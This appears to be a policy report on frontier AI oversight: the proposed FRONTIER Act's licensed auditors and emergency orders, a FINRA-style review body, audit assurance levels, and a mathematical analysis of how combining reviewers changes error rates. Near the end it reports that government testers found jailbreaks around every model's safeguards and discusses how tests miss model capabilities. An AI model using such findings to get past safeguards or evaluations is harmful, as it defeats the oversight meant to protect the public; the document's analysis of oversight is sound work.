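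The IVO can ask for unredacted documents, staff interviews, access to systems and anything else it reasonably needs. The developer can impose security rules if narrowly drawn to protect trade secrets, and the IVO must disclose any important limit on what it could see. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a draft before officials see the findings. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about the findings, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

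The bill's standard is a strange one to give an auditor. An IVO would have to decide whether safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. That could mean weighing faster drug discovery against a small and unknown chance of an epidemic, whereas financial auditors check accounts against rules that somebody else has written. Two competent and honest IVOs could apply the standard to the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and the developer would be free to hire the more optimistic one.

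The bill also makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Audit firms might refuse the work without some protection, because one claim could bankrupt them. But this immunity means a careless IVO has almost nothing to fear except losing its licence. The federal bill leaves developers open to lawsuits, whereas California's SB 813 would have shielded them.

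### Nobody approves the release

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to approve a model before its release, and a developer doesn't need a certificate from an IVO. A developer must publish its report on the model by the time it deploys the model, and a large developer must also have a current registration and have paid a fee. Since IVO reports can be six months apart, a company could release several models between reports. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after a major change, but the model can stay in use during the assessment.

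If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary can also act without a referral, in two stages:

- A provisional order can suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use at once. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
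- A final order needs a written finding with the facts behind it. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the provisional order. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill therefore makes the Commerce Secretary the only approving body, and only in an emergency.

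This power would also replace the methods the government used in the summer of 2026. The bill makes it the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could still have taken Fable 5 offline within hours, and a provisional order could easily have covered the 18 days of controls. But the department would have had to state its preliminary reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, and to notify Congress within three days. An official might still get around the clause by giving another reason, such as espionage.

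Developers would have reason to worry that a provisional order could hold up a model for 45 days on the Secretary's preliminary judgment alone. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional claims.

The larger gap in the bill arises when an IVO finds a developer's safeguards inadequate but doesn't think disaster is imminent. The developer must answer the report honestly, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting the advice. Publicity would put some pressure on the developer, as would the knowledge that a court might later read the report. Fathom, which otherwise praised the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix such problems early. Without that power, an IVO whose advice was being ignored might be tempted to say disaster was imminent when it wasn't.

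### State law and the bill's prospects

In exchange for these duties, developers would get a single set of rules. The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses that use AI, and apply general laws such as those against fraud.

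The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The July bill would block them less broadly but with no end date. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, had doubts about the draft but called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

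By early December the bill had not become law, and its sponsors were no longer clearly working together. It began with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November. On November 19 Trahan outlined a revision that would let stronger state laws stand, extend independent verification and allow federal officials to order a developer to correct weak safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The power to order corrections would fill the gap Fathom had pointed out. The revision would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

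*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, so she may not need many Republican votes in the House. She would still need the president's signature, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets on January 3 must start again. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that two of the three speakers at a Washington panel on December 1 did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year, and that the third expected some movement but doubted how comprehensive it would be.

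### How much an audit could establish

A law can require an audit even if nobody knows how to do one well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) addresses this problem. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, led policy research at OpenAI before founding AVERI, and he wrote it with a large group of co-authors. The paper defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep and secure access to non-public information. The scope is wider than most laws require and includes deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, the theft of models or data, and harms that emerge from widespread use, such as unhealthy dependence on a chatbot.

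The paper grades audits by how much confidence they can justify, using four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, which is about the best of current practice, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, seeing some private information but relying heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they examine the whole company, with much more access to its internal information and less reliance on its claims. Level 3 requires even deeper access. A level 4 audit would be continuous and would remain reliable even if the company were actively trying to deceive the auditor. Countries might demand this level before relying on each other's promises in a treaty.

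Brundage and his co-authors recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Auditors cannot currently provide levels 3 or 4. The FRONTIER Act's access rights look roughly sufficient for level 2, so an IVO could probably catch a developer that was careless or overconfident, but it could not guarantee catching one that was hiding something. An auditor who received only Boeing's outdated safety analysis of MCAS might well have accepted it too.

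The scale is useful because, without it, a developer could use "independently audited" to describe either a week of testing through a public interface or a year of work inside the company. A legislature could remove this ambiguity by setting the minimum level that a developer's audit must reach. The FRONTIER Act instead leaves the minimum requirements for IVO assessments to the Under Secretary.

### Hassabis's standards body and the FINRA model

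Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers one body to a market. In July 2026 he proposed an industry-funded organisation with a board of independent technical experts and federal oversight. Developers would submit their most capable models for a review of up to 30 days before release. The reviews would be voluntary at first and mandatory later. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the plan, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*.

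The companies that would fund the body and submit to its reviews have praised the plan, which could mean that it is sensible or that it is lenient. There is no way to tell which while the plan remains voluntary. A developer that disliked a review's result could release its model anyway. The body would have the power to approve deployments only if participation were compulsory and its refusals had legal force, and both would almost certainly require legislation from Congress.

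| | IVOs under the FRONTIER Act | Hassabis's body |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviewers | Several, in competition | One |
| Who pays | Each developer pays its own IVO | The industry jointly |
| What they examine | The company's framework, governance and safeguards | Individual models |
| When | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | For up to 30 days before release |
| Power to stop a release | None; an IVO can only refer an emergency to the Commerce Secretary | None while reviews are voluntary |

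The model for this design is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms that trade with the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules of conduct, examines its members, and fines or expels those that break the rules. Members' fees cover most of its costs, but people from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on its board.

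FINRA works under a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can rewrite them. The SEC also inspects FINRA and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished, and a firm that loses there can go to a federal appeals court. This supervision also has a constitutional purpose. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a firm under a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the procedure probably gave a private body too much government power. An AI standards body that could block a model with immediate effect would face the same objection, so a public agency would have to be ready to review its refusals within days.

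The comparison is weaker for product approval. FINRA mainly supervises firms, though in many public share offerings brokers can't begin selling until FINRA says it has no objection to the underwriters' fees and terms. It doesn't decide whether the shares are a good investment. Hassabis's organisation would have to judge the product itself, which is closer to what the FDA does.

An industry-funded body also depends more on each member when it has few of them. FINRA can offend any one of its firms without much risk to its budget. By Ball and Ramakrishnan's count of frontier developers, each might supply a tenth or more of an AI standards body's income. As long as membership was voluntary, one angry member could badly damage the body's budget by leaving. Compulsory fees, set by a formula that the members don't control, would remove most of this leverage.

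### The White House version

The Trump administration considered a similar body in July 2026. Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, and Trump had not yet seen it. Officials wanted to answer complaints from Anthropic and OpenAI about the improvised restrictions of that summer. They sped up their work after the Chinese company Moonshot set off a fall in AI-related shares by releasing Kimi K3, a cheaper rival to the leading American models.

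By early December the administration had not announced such a body. The voluntary framework it finished in August may have made Bessent's plan less urgent, but there is no public evidence that the administration dropped it.

The plan would have had financial firms and AI developers set the safety standards together, which is worth keeping whatever happens to the rest of the plan. Banks want capable AI, but they are also among the first targets when criminals get better hacking tools, so they would have good reason to resist a standard that suited only the developers. They would be less useful on biological weapons or loss of control, where they have no special knowledge and no greater stake than anyone else. The SEC is an odd choice to supervise AI laboratories. It knows how to oversee a self-regulating industry, but, like a new agency, it would have to hire people who understand frontier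 models.

### What private bodies could do better

Pay is probably the best argument for both designs. The main federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. A private auditor can offer salaries closer to what those companies pay and charge developers for the cost. Split equally among five developers, the $100 million a year that Sexton wanted for CAISI would be $20 million each, or about 0.6% of what a company at the FRONTIER Act's top threshold spends on AI in an average year. A public agency could do the same, but only if Congress passed a law exempting it from the pay scale and charging developers a fee, as it has done for some financial regulators.

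An auditor's technical skill depends partly on pay and partly on practice. An auditor that works with several developers sees how each of them tests for the same danger, and can tell a developer when its methods have fallen behind. Competing auditors may also try different approaches, so one may find a weakness that another misses. A single body lacks this variety, but it can build one large team and compare every frontier model using the same tests.

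Private review could also be faster. An IVO that has spent a year inside a company already knows its systems and staff when a new model is ready. It could also adopt a new test without federal rulemaking, if its licence allowed it. A FINRA-style body might be slower than its supporters expect, because the SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested change to FINRA's rules, and several frontier models could come out in that time. Such a body would do better to keep its tests in guidance that it can revise freely and use formal rules only for its powers and procedures.

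A president can dismiss the head of an agency but not an auditor's staff. CAISI's changes of director in 2026, and its officials' move towards the White House, show why this protection is attractive. It is only partial, however, because in the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary appoints the official who grants and revokes licences, and alone decides on emergency orders. An IVO that embarrassed the administration could have trouble keeping its licence. The SEC is also less independent than it used to be, because a presidential order of February 2025 requires it to submit significant rules to the White House for review.

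Foreign governments might accept an audit from a private organisation more readily than a ruling from an American agency whose reasoning is secret. In shipping, many governments have long let private classification societies inspect ships on their behalf, and ports in other countries accept the certificates. The European code of practice already calls for signatories to use independent outside evaluators in many cases, so one audit could in principle serve regulators on both sides of the Atlantic. Competing auditors with offices and licences in several countries fit this role better than a body that American companies fund and an American agency supervises. An order like the Fable directive would be a problem for either, since it would cut off any auditor who was a foreign national.

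### Choices that would make or break either design

In July, Nguyen and colleagues thought the industry and the administration might soon agree on the FINRA idea, and argued that its success would depend on the details of its design. One such detail is what the reviewer certifies. If the reviewer should certify the developer's processes and monitoring, as they prefer, then the single 30-day review is the weakest part of Hassabis's plan, and an IVO that stays with a developer all year is the better model. The two could be combined, with a short examination before release and continuous checks afterwards.

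The complaint about unstated uncertainty could apply to IVOs too. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to describe its methods and any limits on its work, but it doesn't specifically require the IVO to say how confident it is in its conclusions or how far a test result might be from the truth. An official deciding whether to suspend a model would need to know whether the IVO thought a danger was almost certain or only possible.

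Somebody also has to choose the standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association that fought Connecticut's law, said at the December panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures, and suggested using established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. He is right that the definition should come first, although waiting for a complete international standard could delay audits for years. A legislature could begin with a few requirements that auditors can already check, such as who has access to a model's weights and whether staff ran the tests promised in the framework.

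Keith reported that Utah legislators are considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers to make an annual auditor's fee depend on the result, and leaves the conflict rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. But a developer can decline to renew the contract of an IVO it finds too strict. The Under Secretary could instead assign an IVO to each developer for a fixed term and collect the fee. This would give up some of the competition Hadfield wanted, because IVOs would compete for licences and later assignments from the government instead of for contracts with developers.

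The most basic choice is what role the government should have. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. Licensed and industry-funded bodies do not have to replace it. The SEC oversees FINRA, and the FRONTIER Act keeps the emergency power in the Commerce Department. The danger is that Congress creates a private body but gives the public supervisor too little money to check that body's work.

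MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, who has proposed mandatory government reviews, objects that outside testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace the government. Clearances are the easier problem, since private employees of defence contractors already hold them. Capacity will be harder to find. The FRONTIER Act delays the IVO requirement until a year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its licence, and orders a yearly report on whether enough IVOs exist. The organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models, such as SecureBio, have gained much of it by working for the developers. If the Under Secretary reads the requirement of independence from the AI industry strictly, the best-qualified applicants could fail to get a licence.

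## How the number and order of reviewers changes the errors

Most of the designs discussed so far would have more than one reviewer assess a model. An auditor may report to an agency, several auditors may compete for the same developer's business, or the developer's own safety staff may decide before a regulator does. Adding a second reviewer with a simple yes-or-no vote reduces one kind of error and increases the other, depending on what happens when the two reviewers disagree.

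### The loss from one reviewer

The calculation needs five quantities:

- p is the share of submitted models that are dangerous.
- b is the false-negative rate, the chance that a reviewer approves a dangerous model.
- a is the false-positive rate, the chance that a reviewer holds back a safe model.
- D is the loss from releasing a dangerous model.
- S is the loss from holding back a safe one.

The chance that a submission is dangerous and the reviewer approves it is p·b, and that mistake costs D. The chance that it is safe and the reviewer refuses it is (1 − p)·a, and that mistake costs S. One reviewer's expected loss per submission is therefore:

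p·b·D + (1 − p)·a·S

D and S also determine when a reviewer should refuse a model. Suppose a reviewer has seen the evidence and thinks a model has probability r of being dangerous. The expected harm is r·D from releasing it and (1 − r)·S from holding it back, so the reviewer should refuse whenever r is above S/(S + D). If a dangerous release is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the reviewer should refuse any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

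Approving a harmful product and delaying a useful one can both cause large losses, which are hard to measure even in medicine. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) gives an example of each. An FDA epidemiologist linked the painkiller Vioxx, which the agency had approved, to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003. A critic of the agency blamed the late arrival of the heart drug alprenolol for more than 10,000 American deaths a year, though without rigorous statistics.

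### Two reviewers: both must approve, or either can

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of arranging people who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another. The paper is about investment projects and whole economies, but its algebra works for any kind of approval.

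Take two reviewers with the same error rates who make their mistakes independently. If both must approve, a dangerous model gets out only when both miss it, which has probability b². A safe model gets out only when both approve it, which has probability (1 − a)², so they hold it back with probability 1 − (1 − a)², or a(2 − a). The expected loss is:

p·b²·D + (1 − p)·a(2 − a)·S

If either approval is enough, the squares change places. A dangerous model gets out unless both reviewers catch it, which has probability b(2 − b), and a safe model has to wait only if both refuse it, which has probability a²:

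p·b(2 − b)·D + (1 − p)·a²·S

Subtracting one loss from the other shows that requiring both approvals is better when:

D/S > [(1 − p)/p] × [a(1 − a)] / [b(1 − b)]

Sah and Stiglitz explain this condition through split decisions. Both arrangements release a model that both reviewers approve and hold back one that both refuse. When the reviewers disagree, a hierarchy holds the model back and a polyarchy releases it. The choice therefore depends on whether models that divide the reviewers are, on average, worth releasing. When the total stakes on each side are equal (p·D = (1 − p)·S), requiring both approvals is better if the reviewers are more prone to approve dangerous models than to refuse safe ones.

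Authors differ on which error they call Type I and which Type II, just as they differ on what "false positive" means. Sah and Stiglitz call approving a bad project a Type II error, while Carpenter and Ting call it Type I.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, developers submit 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. Each reviewer approves 20% of the dangerous models and refuses 10% of the safe ones.

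| Arrangement | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 95 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 2 | 180.5 |
| Two reviewers, either can approve | 18 | 9.5 |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 5.2 | 26.6 |
| Two pairs; both members of at least one pair must approve | 3.9 | 34.3 |

Two reviewers would disagree about 187 models on average. Holding them all back would prevent 16 dangerous releases but wrongly refuse 171 safe models, so it is worthwhile only if D/S, the harm of a dangerous release divided by the harm of a wrongful refusal, exceeds about 10.7. Below that, it is better to release any model that either reviewer approves.

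For any error rates, the single reviewer's figures are exactly halfway between those for the two-reviewer arrangements. So if reviews cost nothing and the error rates are fixed, there is always a way of using a second opinion that is at least as good as doing without one.

The D/S ratio needed to justify requiring both approvals rises quickly as dangerous models become rarer. It would have to exceed about 56 if 1% of submissions were dangerous, and about 562 if one in a thousand were. A second veto could still be justified, because D may be enormous.

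D may be so large that refusing every model would be better than either arrangement. The single reviewer approves 855 safe models and ten dangerous ones, or 85.5 safe models for each dangerous one, so refusing every model would be better than relying on that reviewer if D is more than 85.5 times S. Requiring two approvals raises this threshold to about 385. Someone who thinks a dangerous model could kill millions of people might put D/S far above that, and should want much better tests, or safeguards that limit the harm, before trusting two reviewers of this quality.

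A larger group can reduce both errors at once, as the last two rows of the table show. Sah and Stiglitz prove that enough reviewers in a suitable arrangement can come as close to perfect decisions as anyone likes, as long as each does better than chance, but cost prevents this. They also found that each added level improves decisions less than the last while raising the cost. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) examines the best size and voting rule for a committee.

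### Challenger, and the order of reviews

NASA faced the same two errors with the space shuttle, since it could launch one that would fail or ground one that would have flown safely. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlapping offices, which look wasteful, can make government more reliable. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's work to cover both errors and applied the theory to NASA before and after it lost Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. Disastrous and timely launches are both less likely when several offices must each clear a launch, and both more likely when any one office can clear it.

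Challenger formally had to pass a series of reviews before launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in cold weather. NASA officials objected to the advice, Thiokol's managers reversed it, and the officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute. The presidential commission on the accident, quoted by the National Academies, found that a redundant safety programme from the Apollo years had become ineffective by 1986. It listed causes including cuts to safety staff and their lack of independence from management. Reviewers provide much less protection than the b² in the formula suggests if others can talk them out of a refusal.

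If the reviewers are independent, their order doesn't affect the errors, but it affects how much work each does. When both must approve, the second reviewer sees only the 865 models the first approved, for 1,865 reviews in all. When either can approve, the second sees only the 135 the first refused, for 1,135 in all. A body that requires several approvals should therefore usually start with its cheapest useful test, so that the expensive ones cover fewer models. Each extra stage also adds time, unless the reviewers work in parallel.

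The order can affect the errors if the second reviewer knows what the first decided. An agency that has received an auditor's approval may check less carefully for problems, and the auditor may be less careful because it expects the agency to catch what it misses.

### When every reviewer has the same blind spot

Reviewers may not make their mistakes independently, because they often rely on similar tests. Suppose every reviewer misses the same tenth of dangerous models, and each still misses 20% overall. In the example, five of the 50 dangerous models then pass every review. Each reviewer also misses one in nine of the other 45, so two reviewers both miss one in 81 of them, or about 0.6 models on average. Requiring both approvals therefore releases about 5.6 dangerous models instead of 2.

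The second reviewer holds back as many safe models as before but now prevents less harm, so the cut-off for requiring both approvals rises from a D/S of 10.7 to about 19.2. Even ten reviewers who all had to approve would still release the five invisible models, and they would hold back about 619 of the 950 safe ones.

Shared mistakes about safe models have the opposite effect. If both reviewers raise the same false alarms, requiring both approvals holds back fewer than 180.5 safe models. If the two reviewers always agree, they make the same errors as a single reviewer, and the second adds only expense.

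Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A spacecraft gains little from a second pump if the same fault stops both. NASA's Jones (2024) recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, separating the systems, and avoiding shared power and control, though shared vulnerabilities may remain. For AI review, this would mean auditors that design their own tests and have their own access to the model, rather than all interpreting the same results from the developer.

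A shared boss can also make reviewers less independent. Sah and Stiglitz compared organisations in which each official chooses their own successor with ones in which the senior official chooses both successors. When the senior official chooses, it is more likely that both successors are competent, and also more likely that neither is. They conclude that if average performance were equal, a risk-averse society would prefer each official to choose separately. Under the FRONTIER Act, a poor Commerce Secretary could weaken both the licensing of auditors and the use of emergency orders.

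### What one reviewer can do alone

A single reviewer can reduce one type of error by moving its threshold, but this increases the other type. Suppose its danger scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for safe models and one for dangerous models, and its current threshold produces the error rates in the example. To release only two dangerous models, it would have to hold back about 337 safe ones. Two independent reviewers who must both approve would also release only two dangerous models, but they would hold back 180.5 safe ones, because the second set of tests adds information.

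The second reviewer's information can be used without adding a second veto. If one body received both reviewers' scores and decided on the average, it could release the same two dangerous models while holding back only about 100 safe ones. The simple two-reviewer arrangements do worse because they discard information. Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers tell each other only whether they judged a project good or bad, even if they know more. With only those verdicts, a model that narrowly fails one review and easily passes the other is treated the same as one that barely passes the first and badly fails the second.

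This favours having several testers and one decision maker who reads their full results. It is also a decent argument for a single regulator, provided that the regulator buys outside evidence and understands it. But a biased or frightened decision maker can misuse any amount of good evidence. If officials pressed the regulator to approve a model, it could ignore both reports, while an independent auditor with its own veto could still refuse.

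The cost of reviews can also make a single reviewer the best choice. In the case of the shared blind spot, if D is 15 times S, one reviewer's errors cost 245 S in total. Requiring approval from two reviewers raises this to about 264 S. Requiring approval from only one of the two lowers it to about 226 S but takes 135 extra reviews. If each review costs more than about 14% of S, the single reviewer has the lowest total cost of the three options.

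For a frontier model, a review probably costs much less than that, because a wrongful refusal can cost a developer tens of millions of dollars. But expert staff are scarcer than money. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) emphasises that the quality of a decision depends on the time and effort people put into it. Splitting a small group of experts between two bodies could leave both less accurate than one larger body.

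### Agencies, auditors and process reviews

If an agency decides only on models that an auditor has already approved, the two form a hierarchy. A government that needs every relevant department to agree has a longer hierarchy, which seems to be what Lutnick wanted for GPT-5.6. With the error rates in the example, five independent departments would release almost no dangerous models but would hold back 389 of the 950 safe ones.

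A developer decides whether to submit a model before any outside body reviews it. OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra at that earlier stage. Even a single regulator is therefore the second reviewer of most models, though the first reviewer, the developer, has money at stake.

A market for auditors becomes a polyarchy if a release needs only one certificate and a developer can try another auditor after a refusal. In the example, one auditor approves 20% of dangerous models. A developer who can try two auditors gets 36% of them approved, and one who can try five gets 67%. As Sah and Stiglitz point out, any project is almost certain to be approved if it has enough independent chances. A legislature could make the first refusal binding, or at least require the developer to show every later auditor the earlier reports. The FRONTIER Act doesn't make release depend on a certificate, so changing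 auditors under that bill might get a developer a more favorable report but wouldn't expand its right to release a model.

One of the optional limits in Anthropic's framework, which bars the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, also creates something close to a polyarchy, although it appears to provide two layers of protection. If the developer and the evaluator both missed a danger that the agency's staff had spotted, the developer could still deploy the model.

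In process-based review, one decision covers many models. Suppose a developer's flawed process will produce five dangerous models, and a reviewer misses a flawed process as often as it misses a dangerous model, 20% of the time. On average, one dangerous model is deployed whether the reviewer assesses the process once or each model separately. But under process-based review, there is a 20% chance that all five are deployed. If the reviewer assesses the models separately and makes independent mistakes, that chance is about 0.03%.

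The expected-loss formula gives these two cases the same value because it adds up the losses. They aren't equal if several dangerous models would do more harm together than one at a time. On the other hand, the reviewer might suspend its approval after the first model caused an incident, and the other four would then never ship. Wrongful refusals come in groups too, since rejecting a sound process holds up every safe model the developer makes.

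### Developers choose what to submit

The worked example keeps p at 5% whatever the rules are. But a developer considers its chance of approval before deciding whether to submit, and Carpenter and Ting modeled that decision.

In their model, a firm knows more than the regulator about the quality of its product. The firm can submit the product, abandon it, or pay for another experiment whose result both sides see. The firm can run at most two experiments. The regulator, whose standard is higher than the firm's, then approves or refuses the product. It can discourage firms from submitting their worst products, but it can't reliably screen out those just below its standard. The average quality of the products it approves is often only just good enough.

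When applying costs more, a submission is more likely to end in a wrongful approval, because a firm that pays a high price to submit shows confidence in its product and the regulator approves more readily. Wrongful approvals are also more likely after a short period of testing for firms that can test cheaply, which are usually large, and after a long period for firms that find testing expensive, which are usually smaller. The pattern for wrongful refusals is the reverse.

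Carpenter and Ting tested the predictions about wrongful approvals on new drugs that the FDA had approved over about 25 years, and found consistent support. They left out wrongful refusals because it is almost impossible to know which rejected drugs would have worked. In their data, much of the selection happens before a regulator sees a drug. Firms had submitted only 2,789 of the 16,723 drugs with reliable records of human testing, or about one in six, and had abandoned the others or left them in limbo.

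A strict approving body can therefore prevent harm by deterring submissions, without refusing anything. In the worked example, a dangerous model has a 36% chance of approval if either reviewer can approve it and a 4% chance if both must. A developer with doubts about a model has much less reason to submit it when both must approve. If this halved the number of dangerous submissions from 50 to 25, a single reviewer would release five dangerous models instead of ten, with no improvement in its tests. But deterrence doesn't solve the problem of shared blind spots, because developers will confidently submit a dangerous model if they can't see its flaws either.

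Carpenter and Ezell note that approval models like this one assume the regulator can see that a test has taken place and knows what it cost. A frontier AI developer, however, can run many tests in private and submit the system after one good result. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require developers to register tests in advance or share their complete testing records.

### Recall and released weights

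D depends partly on how long a dangerous model stays in use. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that a firm tests before launch and that everyone keeps learning about afterwards. A planner acting in the public interest would set three cut-offs for the probability that the product is good. It would abandon a product in testing if the probability fell to the lowest cut-off, withdraw a product already in use if it fell to the middle one, and launch a product if it rose to the highest. So a product can need stronger evidence to enter the market than to stay on it.

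In their model, withdrawal is free and ends the harm at once. Withdrawing a hosted AI model comes fairly close to this. Suppose a dangerous model does harm of 2 S every month. If it would stay in use for 15 months, D is 30 S, and in the original example both reviewers should have to approve it. If the developer could recall it after four months, D would be only 8 S, and approval from either one would be enough.

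Henry and colleagues recommend lenient standards only when a good product, perhaps a vaccine, would bring the public large benefits that the firm can't turn into profit. A strict regulator could discourage the firm from testing such a product at all. For products with smaller benefits of this kind, they would keep approval and withdrawal standards at the levels best for society and use liability to stop firms from spending too long on doubtful products. California's failed SB 813 would have offered certified developers a legal defence. On this reasoning, that defence could be justified only by evidence that frontier models bring large benefits their developers can't turn into profit.

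Recall also can't undo harm that has already happened, such as the design of a pathogen in a model's first week. It lowers D only if the harm builds up gradually and someone notices it.

Releasing a model's weights removes even this protection. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities whose effects become clear only after they start, when undoing them is costly. They ask when a regulator should promise not to reconsider its decision. Once weights are published, reconsidering achieves very little, so the protection has to come from the original decision. This, along with the ease of removing safeguards, is a reason to set a stricter threshold for releasing weights than for hosting the same model.

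### A threshold for each kind of harm

Drug trials show how much the best threshold can vary. The FDA's usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for the threshold for each disease that would minimise the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. They based their measure of harm on the 2010 US Burden of Disease Study.

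For pancreatic cancer, which has few effective treatments and kills most patients quickly, they found that the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%. These patients lose much more if the agency rejects a useful drug than if they try a useless one. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. The 2.5% standard was therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

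An AI regulator should likewise expect to use several thresholds, because S is unusually high for a hacking model if hospitals and banks need it to repair their systems during a wave of attacks, while D is unusually high for a model that can help design pathogens.

Isakov and colleagues could estimate their costs from records of death and disability. A regulator has no such records for an AI catastrophe, so it can't calculate a figure like 23.9%. It could still publish the highest probability of danger it would accept for each kind of harm. A limit of 1% implies that D is 99 times S, and developers or the public could then argue that the ratio is too high or too low.

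## How much the tests can tell any reviewer

A reviewer's mistakes come partly from the reviewer and partly from the evidence. If a safe model and a dangerous one produce the same test results, an agency, an auditor and the developer's own staff will all treat the two models alike, however skilled or honest the reviewers are. Changing the threshold or requiring a second approval based on the same tests would not distinguish the models. Nobody has measured how much of the total error comes from the tests, but the record of 2025 and 2026 suggests that much of it does.

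### Dangers that the tests miss

A test can fail to show what a model can do, sometimes simply because it was run on an earlier version. In spring 2026 some people argued that Claude Mythos Preview was hardly better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* traces part of the confusion to benchmark results from an early internal copy, which was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger copy. By contrast, METR, which tests frontier models for several developers, examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

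Testers also limit how long a model may work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on hacking tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In other experiments it allowed up to 100 million. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that recent models gain the most from a larger allowance. A low cap therefore most understates the abilities of the models that reviewers have most reason to worry about.

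A model's abilities can also grow after the test. About a month after the launch of Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version with the same product name on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed. The newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts. Customers also add abilities when they connect a model to other software, and a reviewer can't test tools that haven't been built yet. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that models able to search or run code are becoming more useful for biological design.

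Safeguards are hard to test because far more people attack them after launch than before. AISI's testers found some way around the safeguards of every system they examined, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement of December 2025. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is progress, but several hours is not long for a determined attacker.

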